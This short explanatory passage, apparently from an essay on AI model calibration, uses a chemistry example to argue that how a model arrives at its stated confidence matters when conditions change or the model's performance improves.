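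For many purposes, a model's stated confidence only needs to be accurate. A doctor who asks a model the same kind of question every day can test its stated confidence on a few hundred old cases, then use it without knowing how the model produces it. The method matters more when she can't run such a test, or when conditions have changed since someone did. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence for every chemistry answer because it got 60% of them right during training. If the developer later improves the model so that it gets 90% right, it may still give 60%. It will also give 60% when it has misinterpreted the question. If it instead estimated how likely each answer was to be right, its stated confidence could rise after the improvement and fall when a question was unclear.
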